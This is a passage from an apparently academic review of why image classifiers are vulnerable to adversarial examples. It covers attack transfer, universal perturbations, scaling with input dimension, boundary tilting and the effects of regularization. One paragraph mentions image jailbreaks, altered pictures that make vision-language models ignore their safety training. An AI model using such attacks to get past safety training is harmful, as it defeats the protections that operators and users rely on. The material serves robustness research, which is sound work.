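Agreement on the wrong class was also weaker than on MNIST. When two networks both misclassified an example made for VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, which is far above chance because there are 999 wrong labels. But when the attacker chose the wrong label in advance, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time. Attacking four networks together raised the rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%.

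Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested the role of linearity by making a network more linear. They removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a CIFAR-10 network, retrained it briefly and used it as the source of an iterated FGSM attack with ε = 0.03. At the best point in the retraining, the attack's success rate against three other networks rose from 62–65% to 90–93%.

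They then left the network intact and changed only the gradient calculation. A ReLU normally blocks the gradient when its input is negative, but their method, LinBP, lets the gradient through as if the later ReLUs were absent. Average attack success against five other networks rose from 51.5% to 78.4%. One interpretation is that networks differ in which ReLUs block the gradient, but their weights point in shared directions.

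Guo and colleagues called the linearity hypothesis "partially verified", which seems fair. Removing ReLUs without retraining made single-step attacks transfer less well, because the network had become inaccurate. Two other methods, which disturb a network's intermediate layers, reached averages of about 74%, so a more linear gradient isn't the only way to improve transfer.

### One perturbation for many images

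Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point it starts from, so a perturbation should work on many different images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) tested this with universal perturbations built from 10,000 ImageNet training images. The algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through the images in turn. If v does not yet change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to v and projects the result back onto the norm ball.

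With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, a single v changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of Euclidean length 2,000 changed 85% of labels, while random vectors of the same length changed 10%. The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one made for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of five others.

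To look for a cause, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the shortest path from each image to CaffeNet's decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, all these paths are parallel. CaffeNet's paths pointed in different directions but lay mostly within a space of few dimensions. A 100-dimensional space captured much of their variation, and a random vector of length 2,000 from that space changed 38% of labels. So the directions that change one image's label are related to those that change another's, though no single direction dominates. Researchers have since proved that a universal direction exists for certain trained networks.

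The same experiments count against the stronger claim that the starting point doesn't matter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also took an FGSM perturbation made for one randomly chosen image and added it to the others. It changed far fewer labels than a universal perturbation of similar length. An attacker therefore has to search over many images to find a direction that works on most of them.

High success rates also require more than one linear boundary. In the earlier test on 3s and 7s, the attacker had to add the pattern to one class and subtract it from the other, so one fixed vector could have fooled only one class. With 1,000 classes, a single vector can push almost every image towards the same few labels, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed. A linear classifier with many classes could behave this way, but so could a classifier with curved boundaries in which a few classes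 occupy large regions.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a more directly linear construction based on the Jacobian of a hidden layer, the matrix of rates at which the layer's outputs change with each input. The leading singular vectors of this matrix are the input directions that change the layer's outputs most. Universal perturbations made from these vectors needed only a few images to compute and fooled networks at fairly high rates, which suggests that a layer's linear approximation is similar from one image to the next.

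### Research on transfer since 2025

Recent work focuses less on linearity itself and more on whether two models have learned similar representations. Stevinson and colleagues separated these two factors in small synthetic networks with two linear layers. The first layer compressed the evidence for seven classes into two dimensions, so the directions representing different classes had to overlap. Evidence for one class therefore also changed the scores of others, and an attacker can exploit this interference.

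Researchers trained networks from different random starting points and measured how often attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were statistically independent, each network arranged its classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When pairs of inputs tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. All of these networks were linear, so linearity can't account for the difference in transfer rates.

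The result undermines one step of the 2014 argument, the claim that models trained on the same task will learn similar weights. Here, models learned similar weights only when the structure of the data tightly constrained them. Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as refining the linear one: linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and the arrangement of features determines which directions work. They claim only that this mechanism is sufficient to cause vulnerability. The transfer rates come from the synthetic networks.

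How similar realistic classifiers are to one another depends heavily on how they were trained. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of an image different models are adversarially sensitive to. Attacks transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers, which had almost nothing in common by this measure. They transferred better between adversarially trained classifiers, which resembled one another even when their architectures differed. On the adversarially trained classifiers, plain PGD did about as well as OPS, an attack designed for transfer.

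*Defense That Attacks* (2025) similarly reports that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones. Ordinary models relied on small, local details, which made their perturbations more specific to one model. Their perturbations still transferred well between closely related models, such as from a small vision transformer to a larger version of it.

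These findings make it unlikely that every network resembles a single linear classifier. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends on the pair of models, and that shared pretraining is strongly associated with success. One attack benefited more from a shared underlying network, and another from shared pretraining and training data. The study did not measure gradients, so it can't show whether shared pretraining aids transfer by aligning them.

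Transfer can also fail almost entirely. Image jailbreaks are altered pictures that get a model to ignore its safety training, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes failed attempts to transfer them between vision-language models that attach an image encoder to a language model. Earlier researchers had variously attributed such failures to the behaviour of gradients near the input, brittle features, and weak correlation between the features of different networks.

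## Does vulnerability grow with the number of inputs?

In the linear argument, the largest change an attacker can make to a score is εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs n. Tanay and Griffin object that the score, w·x, also grows with n. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, the ratio of the change to the score stays constant. This ratio determines whether the attack can change the label, because the attacker has to shift the score by more than its original size.

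The earlier classifier with 784 weights of size 0.05 gave an image a score of 4, and aligned changes of just over 0.10 per pixel brought it to zero. Suppose we double the image's width and height by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block, and give every copy the old pixel's weight. With 3,136 pixels, aligned changes of ε = 0.25 move the score by 39.2 instead of 9.8. But the score also rises from 4 to 16 (if the constant b is zero), so the attacker still needs just over 0.10 per pixel.

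This reasoning requires the added weights to match the picture as well as the old ones did. If their signs are unrelated to the picture, their contributions to w·x mostly cancel, and the sum grows only like √n. The attacker's contributions still add up without canceling, so the ratio is no longer constant.

Tanay and Griffin tested their objection on MNIST 3s and 7s at two image sizes, using interpolation to create the extra pixels in the larger images. At both sizes, they added a random change of up to 0.05 to every pixel to make the images more varied. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) at each size and moved the test digits along its weight vector until it misclassified 99% of them.

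| Image size | Pixels | Error on unaltered digits | ℓ2 size that fools 99% | Root-mean-square change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 2.7% | 4.6 | about 0.16 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 2.7% | 31 | about 0.16 |

The larger images had 51 times as many pixels, but the attacker needed almost the same change per pixel as before, and it was just as visible. If the attacker's effect had grown 51-fold while the scores stayed the same, a change of about 0.003 per pixel would have been enough. A linear classifier therefore doesn't necessarily become more vulnerable as its input grows.

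### The weights shrink, but too slowly

The fourth premise of the linear argument, that the average weight does not shrink as n grows, is false for neural networks at the start of training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that engineers usually draw a neuron's starting weights at random with a variance proportional to 1/n, which keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. A typical starting weight is therefore about 1/√n in size, and the aligned change grows like ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n. Vulnerability should then grow with the square root of the number of inputs, more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues predicted.

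For a single neuron with Gaussian weights of variance 1/d, the average absolute weight is √(2/(πd)), so the aligned change is ε√(2d/π). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical size of the output is the root-mean-square pixel value, which is at most 1. The table uses ε = 8/255, and its larger input is a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers.

| | 3,072 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
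|---|---|---|
| Average absolute weight | 0.0144 | 0.0021 |
| Typical output | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Typical change from random signs | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Aligned change | 1.4 | 9.7 |

The larger image has 49 times as many inputs and allows an aligned change 7 times as large. The ratio of this change to the output also grows here, because the random weights are unrelated to the picture and the output stays near 1. Tanay and Griffin expected this ratio to stay constant.

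Much smaller initial weights would reduce the aligned change, but they would also weaken the signal at every layer, so a deep network would fail to train.

### How the size limit should grow

Whether vulnerability grows with d also depends on how large a perturbation the attacker may use at each image size. In the SVM experiment, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation that fooled 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31 as the images grew, although the change to each pixel stayed about the same. Under a fixed ℓ2 limit, the larger images would have looked much harder to attack.

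Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore keep the change per pixel constant. A perturbation that changes each of d coordinates by ε_∞ has an ℓp norm of

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p),

and they use this as the limit for the ℓp norm. With ε_∞ = 8/255, the matching ℓ2 limit is 1.74 for 3,072 inputs and 12.2 for 150,528. An image's own Euclidean length also grows like √d, so this rule keeps the ratio of image to perturbation constant.

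Under this rule the choice of norm stops mattering for the growth rate. If a typical entry of the input gradient has size |g|, the dual norm of the gradient is about d^(1/q)|g|, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The estimated rise in loss is then

ε_∞ · d^(1/p) · d^(1/q)|g| = ε_∞ · d · |g|.

For a network to stay equally robust as images get larger, its gradient entries must shrink like 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, but in a randomly initialised neuron they shrink only like 1/√d.

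With a fixed ℓ2 limit, the same neuron would not become more vulnerable as d increases, because the Euclidean length of its weight vector stays near 1. The predicted growth therefore assumes a constant change per pixel, which is what a fixed ℓ∞ limit allows.

### The theorem for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √d rule holds for a large family of randomly initialised ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. They assume that:

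- each neuron's ReLU is on half the time, independently of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and a path through the network crosses each layer at most once;
- every weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs;
- weights in different layers are independent, and the weights on different connections leaving the same input or neuron are uncorrelated;
- the paths from each input to the output pass through neurons with the same numbers of connections.

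Fully connected networks satisfy the last assumption exactly, and convolutional networks satisfy it except near the edges of the image. Under these assumptions, each entry of a class score's gradient is typically proportional in size to 1/√d. When the limits follow the rule above, the first-order rise in cross-entropy loss is proportional to √d for every ℓp norm. The theorem requires no assumption about the images, unlike results that derive a dependence on dimension from the data distribution.

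The answer does not depend on the network's depth or width. In a network with 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 500 and 100 neurons, and one class score, the rate at which the score changes with a given pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and zero otherwise. The weights are random with mean zero, so when the sum is squared, the cross terms between different paths average to zero and only the squared contributions of individual paths remain.

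There are 500 × 100 = 50,000 paths from the pixel. Each neuron on a path multiplies the path's expected square by 2/(number of inputs) for the weight and by ½ for the chance that the ReLU is on. The expected square is therefore 1/(3,072 × 500 × 100) for one path and 1/3,072 for all 50,000. Making the hidden layers ten times wider would create 100 times as many paths, each with an expected square 100 times smaller, so the total would stay the same.

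The general proof uses a random walk that starts at the score and moves backwards through the network, following a randomly chosen incoming connection at each neuron. The probability of taking a particular path equals that path's expected square. Every walk ends at some input, so these probabilities add up to 1. The symmetry assumption divides this total equally among the d inputs, so each receives 1/d, whatever the layers in between look like.

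The theorem does not cover two common components: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean. Neither has random weights of the required size. The weights in average pooling are fixed at 1/a for a block of a values, smaller than the 1/√a typical of random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that average pooling shrinks the gradients, and that enough of it would remove the dependence on d.

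They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks of each design. The networks with average pooling were about as accurate as the others and more robust, but less robust than the theorem implied. After training, their gradients were about ten times larger than predicted.

### Enlarged photographs

A theorem about random weights may have little relevance to trained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters, and spread out the filters so that each covered a similar part of the picture at every size. From the smallest images to the largest, d grew 64-fold and √d eightfold.

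The ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images rose in proportion to √d, as the theorem predicted for untrained networks, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change. The attacker used PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one step in an 8-bit image.

The larger photographs contain no new information, and a network could undo the enlargement by averaging each block of copies. The added vulnerability therefore comes from the networks, not from a harder task. Adversarial training with PGD reduced the growth in vulnerability with image size, and strong enough training removed it, though accuracy on unaltered images started to fall at about that point. At a given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the photographs to 32 pixels.

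When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead shrank ImageNet photographs from 256 pixels per side, vulnerability depended on size in much the same way. But adversarial training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-sized photographs than on the smaller ones, because the extra pixels added real detail. Enlarging images by copying pixels had not improved that combination.

On the training images, the ℓ1 norm of the gradients fell as training went on and stopped depending on d, even without adversarial training, but on the test images it rose during training and still scaled like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at the start of training.

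### Why the two enlargement experiments disagree

Enlarging the images left Tanay and Griffin's SVM as robust as before but made the convolutional networks more vulnerable, probably because the networks kept part of their random starting weights and the SVM had none. This explanation is an inference from the two training methods, and neither paper makes the comparison.

The weight vector of a linear SVM is a weighted sum of training images. If neighbouring pixels in those images have similar values, neighbouring weights will be similar. The SVM also had a penalty on large weights, and at both image sizes its weights looked like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. With a much weaker penalty, Tanay and Griffin found that the weights on the 28 × 28 digits began to look like random noise.

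A network begins with random weights, and training may not remove the randomness. Suppose two pixels are exact copies and their weights start at 0.03 and −0.03. These weights cancel on every enlarged image, so they do not reduce accuracy. The training loss has the same gradient for both, so each training step changes them by the same amount and the difference of 0.06 remains. An attacker who raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε changes the score by 0.06ε. Larger images have more copies, and so more of these leftover differences.

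That reasoning is exact for models with a separate weight for each pixel. It is only an analogy for convolutional networks, which use the same filter weights across the whole image, but it fits the √d growth of their gradients on test images.

If leftover randomness is the cause, ℓ2 weight decay should help, because it slightly shrinks the differences between the weights of copied pixels at each training step. Galloway, Golubeva, Tanay and colleagues tested this in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, trained a linear model on all ten digits and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.1. They report results relative to the 28-pixel images, which the table converts to absolute figures.

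| Pixels per side | Weight decay | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | none | 92.4% | 54% | 1.4 |
| 56 | none | 92.5% | 18% | 3.5 |
| 56 | 0.01 | 92.3% | 53% | 1.4 |
| 84 | none | 92.2% | 5% | 5.9 |
| 84 | 0.0225 | 92.0% | 52% | 1.5 |
| 112 | none | 91.7% | 5% | 8.4 |
| 112 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 54% | 1.5 |

Without weight decay, the loss under attack rose by roughly 2 to 2.6 for every 28 pixels added to the width, close to the straight line that √d growth would give. With weight decay, it hardly changed. Assuming the usual form of weight decay, a decay of 0.01 would have shrunk the initial difference between two copies to about a tenth of its size over the roughly 23,400 training steps.

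Galloway and colleagues explain the result differently. A linear score equals the length of the weight vector times the image's distance from the decision boundary (with a minus sign on one side of it). Doubling an image's width and height by copying pixels doubles all these distances, so a weight vector of the same length produces scores twice as large. The loss on correctly classified images is then close to zero, so training does little to move the boundary further from them. Weight decay shortens the weight vector, which raises this loss and makes training move the boundary further away. Both effects could contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

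They also blame *batch normalization*, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had used it in their convolutional networks. Galloway and colleagues tested a ReLU network with two hidden layers and no weight decay. As the images grew from 28 to 84 pixels per side, accuracy under an iterated attack fell from 66.7% to 47.6% without batch normalization, and from 22.9% to 6.1% with it on one layer. Batch normalization made the network much more vulnerable at every size, but vulnerability also grew with image size without it.

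With weight decay and no batch normalization, accuracy under attack was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels. At 84 pixels, this lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by 1.3 percentage points. Galloway and colleagues conclude that there is "no inherent relationship" between vulnerability and the number of inputs. Their evidence supports this for enlarged MNIST digits, though they had to increase the weight decay fivefold between 56 and 112 pixels to keep the linear model equally robust. It also agrees with the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment, where a different method of strong regularization removed the growth in vulnerability.

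### Tests on real images

Enlarged digits are an artificial case because every new pixel repeats an old one. Experiments on photographs mostly find that vulnerability rises with resolution, though not always steadily. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness generally fell as inputs grew, but was also poor for very small inputs under every attack except Carlini and Wagner's. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) describes a ResNet-18 trained to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Vulnerability rose with resolution, although the number of independent ways the images varied stayed almost the same.

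The broadest test is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026). They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks on three tasks: recognising 15 kinds of vegetable seed, recognising 30 kinds of food, and identifying which of 10 AI generators had produced a picture. The networks included ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2, MobileNetV3 and a classifier built on CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned images. For each network, they estimated the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

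For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 on the food images and more than 20 on the AI-generated ones as image width grew from 64 to 400 pixels. Its square root, the typical change per pixel, fell by factors of about 2.4 and 4.8. If vulnerability had grown in proportion to √d, the typical change would have fallen by a factor of 6.25, so the vulnerability of the most robust networks grew more slowly than √d.

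Individual networks varied much more. For an undefended ResNet-50, the change per pixel fell by a factor of 2.8 on food images and 11.5 on AI-generated images. The √d rule is therefore a poor guide to any particular trained network, even though the trend was nearly always in the same direction. Attacks aiming for a chosen wrong label also became easier at higher resolution.

Adversarial training made the networks more robust at most sizes but did not remove the trend. This doesn't contradict the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained on images altered just enough to cause an error, a milder method than training on the worst perturbation in a ball. Their smaller images had also lost real detail, so the networks were not solving quite the same task at each size. A network that identifies an image's generator may depend on very faint patterns, which the researchers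 suggest make the effect of resolution stronger. They leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the data or from the networks.

Their CLIP classifier resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network always had the same number of inputs. On the food images, the undefended version still became easier to fool as the originals grew, and the change per pixel needed to fool it fell by a factor of about 2.6. This further complicates the question because n in the linear argument stands for both the number of inputs to the model and the number of values the attacker can set independently, and only the second number changed here.

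*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) separates the number of inputs from the number an attacker can change by keeping the model fixed and confining the perturbation to part of the input space. As a rough first-order estimate, an attacker who can use only a random 1% of the dimensions needs an ℓ2 perturbation about ten times longer to have the same effect, because the usable part of the gradient is typically a tenth as long as the whole.

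*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tests attacks on a vision transformer that flags images unlike its training data. The network takes inputs of 224 or 384 pixels per side, so 32-pixel CIFAR images have to be enlarged first. Attacking the same network was harder when the attacker could alter only the small image before it was enlarged than when the attacker could alter every pixel of the enlarged image.

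## Linear classifiers that resist and the boundary tilting account

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples, and also made the stronger claim that "linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Tanay and Griffin refuted the stronger claim by building a linear classifier with many inputs and no adversarial examples.

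The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of every image is noise, with each pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1. The right half is black (0) in class I and white (1) in class J. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class classified new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left half and about equal on the right.

An attacker who moves a class I image along these weights brightens its right half evenly. At the decision boundary the right half is mid-grey, and people would also place that image between the two classes. If the attacker continues until the classifier is as confident in J as it was in I, the right half is white and the image really belongs to J, so it is not an adversarial example.

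The 2014 arithmetic applies to this classifier, which has 10,000 inputs. If the 5,000 weights on the right half all equal 1, changing each pixel by 8/255 raises the score by only 157. A black right half and a white one differ in score by 5,000, so each is 2,500 from the boundary, and the attacker must change every pixel on the right by 0.5 to reach it. This is an extreme case of the ratio objection, because every pixel that helps the attacker also adds to the original score. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial. It disproves the claim of sufficiency but doesn't show that natural classes behave this way.

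### Visible perturbations on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues supported their explanation with a logistic regression model that failed on altered 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin object that people can easily see those alterations. They also dispute the 2014 remark that the pattern has no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s. The weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7, so the attack makes each digit look more like the average of the other class. By contrast, the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on the panda photograph was faint, fine-grained and meaningless to a human viewer. Tanay and Griffin argue that a simple model's failure under a visible, meaningful change does little to explain a deep network's failure under an invisible one.

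The comparison changes the data as well as the model. On MNIST alone, Szegedy and colleagues needed perturbations of about the same size for a linear classifier as for networks with hidden layers. Much of the difference in how visible the perturbations are may therefore come from comparing digits with photographs. The difference in what they look like is harder to dismiss, but Tanay and Griffin then found linear classifiers with faint, noise-like adversarial perturbations.

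### A boundary close to the data

In their alternative account, real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, on or near a *submanifold*, a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. A decision boundary must cross this surface between the two classes, but it also extends beyond the surface. If the boundary tilts far enough toward the surface, it runs close to the data, and a short step off the surface can cross the boundary. As in the linear explanation, random noise does little harm because it rarely points in the direction of that step.

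To make this precise for a flat boundary, let c be the weight vector scaled to length 1. The signed distance of an image x from the boundary is then d(x) = c·x + c₀, where c₀ is a constant. Moving x by this distance takes it to the boundary, and moving it as far again gives its *mirror image*,

m(x) = x − 2d(x)c,

which the classifier puts in the other class with equal confidence. Tanay and Griffin say that a classifier has no adversarial examples exactly when reflection turns class I into class J and class J into class I. The black and white classes meet this condition, since reflection swaps the two colours and leaves the noise alone.

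The condition is much stricter than the usual definition, which considers only small changes. The mirror image of a handwritten 3 is rarely a convincing 7, so nearly every classifier of real images fails the test, however far away the mirror images are. Tanay and Griffin therefore also define a matter of degree, the *adversarial strength*. If i and j are the average images of the two classes, the strength for class I is

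s = arctan(‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖).

The strength is zero if the mirror image of one average is the other average. It approaches 90 degrees as the mirror image of the first average gets close to the first average, which means a tiny change is enough to fool the classifier.

Only one flat boundary reflects i onto j. It belongs to the *nearest-centroid classifier*, which assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. Its boundary cuts the line between the averages in half at a right angle. Suppose another boundary also passes through the midpoint, but its weight vector makes an angle δ with that line. If the averages are 2a apart:

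- The average i is a·cos δ from the boundary, so it is 2a·cos δ from its mirror image.
- Reflection preserves distances from the midpoint, so i, j and m(i) lie on a circle whose diameter runs from i to j. The triangle they form has a right angle at m(i), which makes the distance from j to m(i) equal to 2a·sin δ.
- The ratio of the two distances is tan δ, so the strength is simply δ, the *deviation angle*.

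If the boundary misses the midpoint, one class has stronger adversarial examples than the other. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, add that for two classes of equal size, the average distance from the training images to the boundary is ½‖j − i‖cos δ, counting misclassified images as negative. This distance is half its maximum when δ is 60 degrees and about 16% of its maximum when δ is 81 degrees.

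### How a boundary can tilt without losing accuracy

Two coordinates are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose x₁ lies between −1.5 and −0.5 in class I and between 0.5 and 1.5 in class J, with averages of −1 and 1. The other coordinate, x₂, stays between −0.001 and 0.001 in both classes, averages zero and carries no information about the class. A classifier decides by the sign of the score x₁ + kx₂. Even with k = 100, it makes no errors, because the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size and x₁ is always at least 0.5 away from zero.

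Now take the input (1, 0), whose score is 1 for every k. Its distance from the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector (1, k), which is √(1 + k²). For k = 10 the distance is 1/√101, or about 0.0995. The shortest path to the boundary runs against the weight vector, so the perturbation is

δ = −(1, 10)/101 ≈ (−0.0099, −0.0990).

The new input is (0.9901, −0.0990), and its score is 0.990 − 10 × 0.0990 = 0, as it should be.

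| k | Deviation angle | Distance to the boundary | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | 45° | 0.707 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.0995 | (−0.0099, −0.0990) |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.0100 | (−0.0001, −0.0100) |

All four classifiers label the data perfectly, so they would score the same on any ordinary test set, but the last can be fooled by a perturbation a hundredth as long as the first requires. That perturbation moves x₂ ten times further from zero than its value in any real input.

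If the data vary more in the tilting direction, tilting costs some accuracy. For data with a two-dimensional normal distribution, Tanay and Griffin calculate the share of points that change class when the boundary tilts from an angle θ₁ to θ₂. With a variance of 1 in the main direction and v in the tilting direction, the share is

(1/π) [arctan(√v · tan θ₂) − arctan(√v · tan θ₁)].

Suppose v is 10⁻⁶ and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees (10% to 90% of a right angle). The bracket is about 0.0063 − 0.0002 = 0.0061, and dividing by π shows that the tilt reclassifies about 0.2% of the points. If the variances were equal, the same tilt would reclassify 40%.

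If the class averages differ only along the main direction, this tilt also brings the data about six times closer to the boundary on average. Tilting to 99% of a right angle would bring them ten times closer again but reclassify 2% of the points. The data must therefore hardly vary at all in some direction for tilting to create extremely strong adversarial examples while reclassifying almost no points. MNIST digits have such directions, because pixels near the corners are nearly always blank.

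### Overfitting and three types of adversarial example

The geometry shows that a boundary can tilt, but not why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting, and they sort adversarial examples by what the tilt achieves:

- *Type 0* examples affect even the nearest-centroid classifier.
- *Type 1* examples affect classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate linear classifier does. Here the vulnerability can be the price of greater accuracy.
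- *Type 2* examples affect classifiers that tilt further still. Some less tilted classifier is at least as accurate, so the vulnerability brings no benefit.

To produce type 2 examples on purpose, they replaced 5% of the black and white images with pure noise but kept the labels. No classifier can do better than guess on the noise images, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. They then trained two SVMs. The first was regularized, which let it misclassify some training images in return for smaller weights, and the second had a *hard margin*, which allows no training errors. The hard-margin SVM separated the noise images by fitting accidental patterns in them, and its boundary tilted almost to a right angle.

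On the MNIST 3s and 7s, they varied the regularization strength over seven settings. The table shows the two extremes, along with two SVMs they trained after standard preprocessing. The last column follows from the cosine formula.

| Data | Training | Deviation angle, share of a right angle | Average distance to the boundary, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, 5% noise images | Regularized | 3.2% | over 99% |
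| Black and white, 5% noise images | Hard margin | 97% | about 5% |
| 3s and 7s | Strongest regularization | 4.8% | over 99% |
| 3s and 7s | Weakest regularization | 92% | about 13% |
| 3s and 7s | Each pixel rescaled first | 95% | about 8% |
| 3s and 7s | PCA whitening first | 100% | close to 0 |

Test error on the digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularization. With weaker regularization, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. As the weights began to look like random noise, the classifier relied more on directions in which the digits vary little. It never tilted along directions with no variation, because a classifier can't use them to fit the training images.

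In 2018, Tanay and Griffin attributed this effect to the scale of the loss, as Galloway and colleagues later did for enlarged digits. Strong weight decay keeps the weights, and hence the margins, small. For a small margin M, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−M)) is about 0.69 − M/2, so every image counts almost equally. Minimizing the loss then maximizes the average distance to the boundary, which gives the direction of the nearest-centroid classifier. With large weights, a few difficult images can determine the boundary's angle. Their tests on every pair of digits fit this account, since strong overfitting depended on how hard the two digits were to separate.

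The last two rows of the table fit the overfitting account less well. Rescaling every pixel to the same variance magnifies the pixels that hardly vary, and PCA whitening does the same for combinations of pixels. Tanay and Griffin chose the regularization that gave the best accuracy in each case, and both SVMs had slightly lower test errors (1.2% and 1.5%) than without preprocessing. After whitening, a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the label, and so was random noise of that size in some cases. Tanay and Griffin class these examples as type 2, but their definition requires a less tilted classifier that is equally accurate, and they don't show one. So strong tilting can occur without the rise in test error that is normally a sign of overfitting, and weight decay prevents this tilting only when applied to weights attached directly to pixels.

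Batch normalization similarly rescales values inside a network. Galloway and colleagues found that adding it to VGG8, a convolutional network, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. The parallel is only suggestive, because they attribute the drop in robustness to information the network loses when it normalizes each batch.

### From flat boundaries to deep networks

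The mathematics above concerns linear classifiers. The perturbations that fooled Tanay and Griffin's overfitted SVMs were faint and looked like noise, as did the one that fooled GoogLeNet, so they hypothesised by analogy that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting. This resemblance is weak evidence, since different causes can produce patterns that look like noise. A curved boundary also has no single tilt angle to measure.

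The hypothesis predicts that regularization should make networks more robust. In 2018 Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with weight decay of either 0.0001 or 0.1. The stronger setting lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the adversarial perturbations became larger and more meaningful to people. But Tanay and Griffin reported that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear.

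Other tests of weight decay on MNIST have given conflicting results. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained fully connected networks with different amounts of weight decay and attacked them with FGSM. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so no setting was consistently the most robust. Weight decay had a much clearer effect on the networks' confidence. Li and colleagues intended this as a test of linearity, but weight decay shrinks the weights without necessarily making a network less linear. The result therefore bears more directly on Tanay and Griffin's remedy. Galloway and colleagues had found large gains from weight decay in a similar network, though with larger images and a different attack.

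Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, came closer to observing tilting in a non-linear model. They arranged two classes as the squares of a 9 by 9 chessboard, with gaps of 0.6 between neighbouring squares, and added noise coordinates for a total of 100 dimensions. A nine-layer network learned the chessboard pattern, with a boundary running through the wide gaps. They then moved each square up or down at random by 0.05 along a third axis. The network now separated the classes mainly along that axis, where a much smaller perturbation could cross the boundary. When they varied the shift from 0.01 to 0.08, the boundary changed abruptly from one kind to the other.

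Yang and colleagues also measured tilt in adversarially trained networks by comparing the input gradient with the line between two training images from different classes. Networks whose scores changed more gradually across the boundary had less tilt, but this correlation doesn't establish that tilt caused the vulnerability. For linear classifiers, they measured tilt from the boundary with the widest margin instead of the nearest-centroid boundary. By that measure, the hard-margin SVM on the noisy black and white images has no tilt, because it is the widest-margin boundary.

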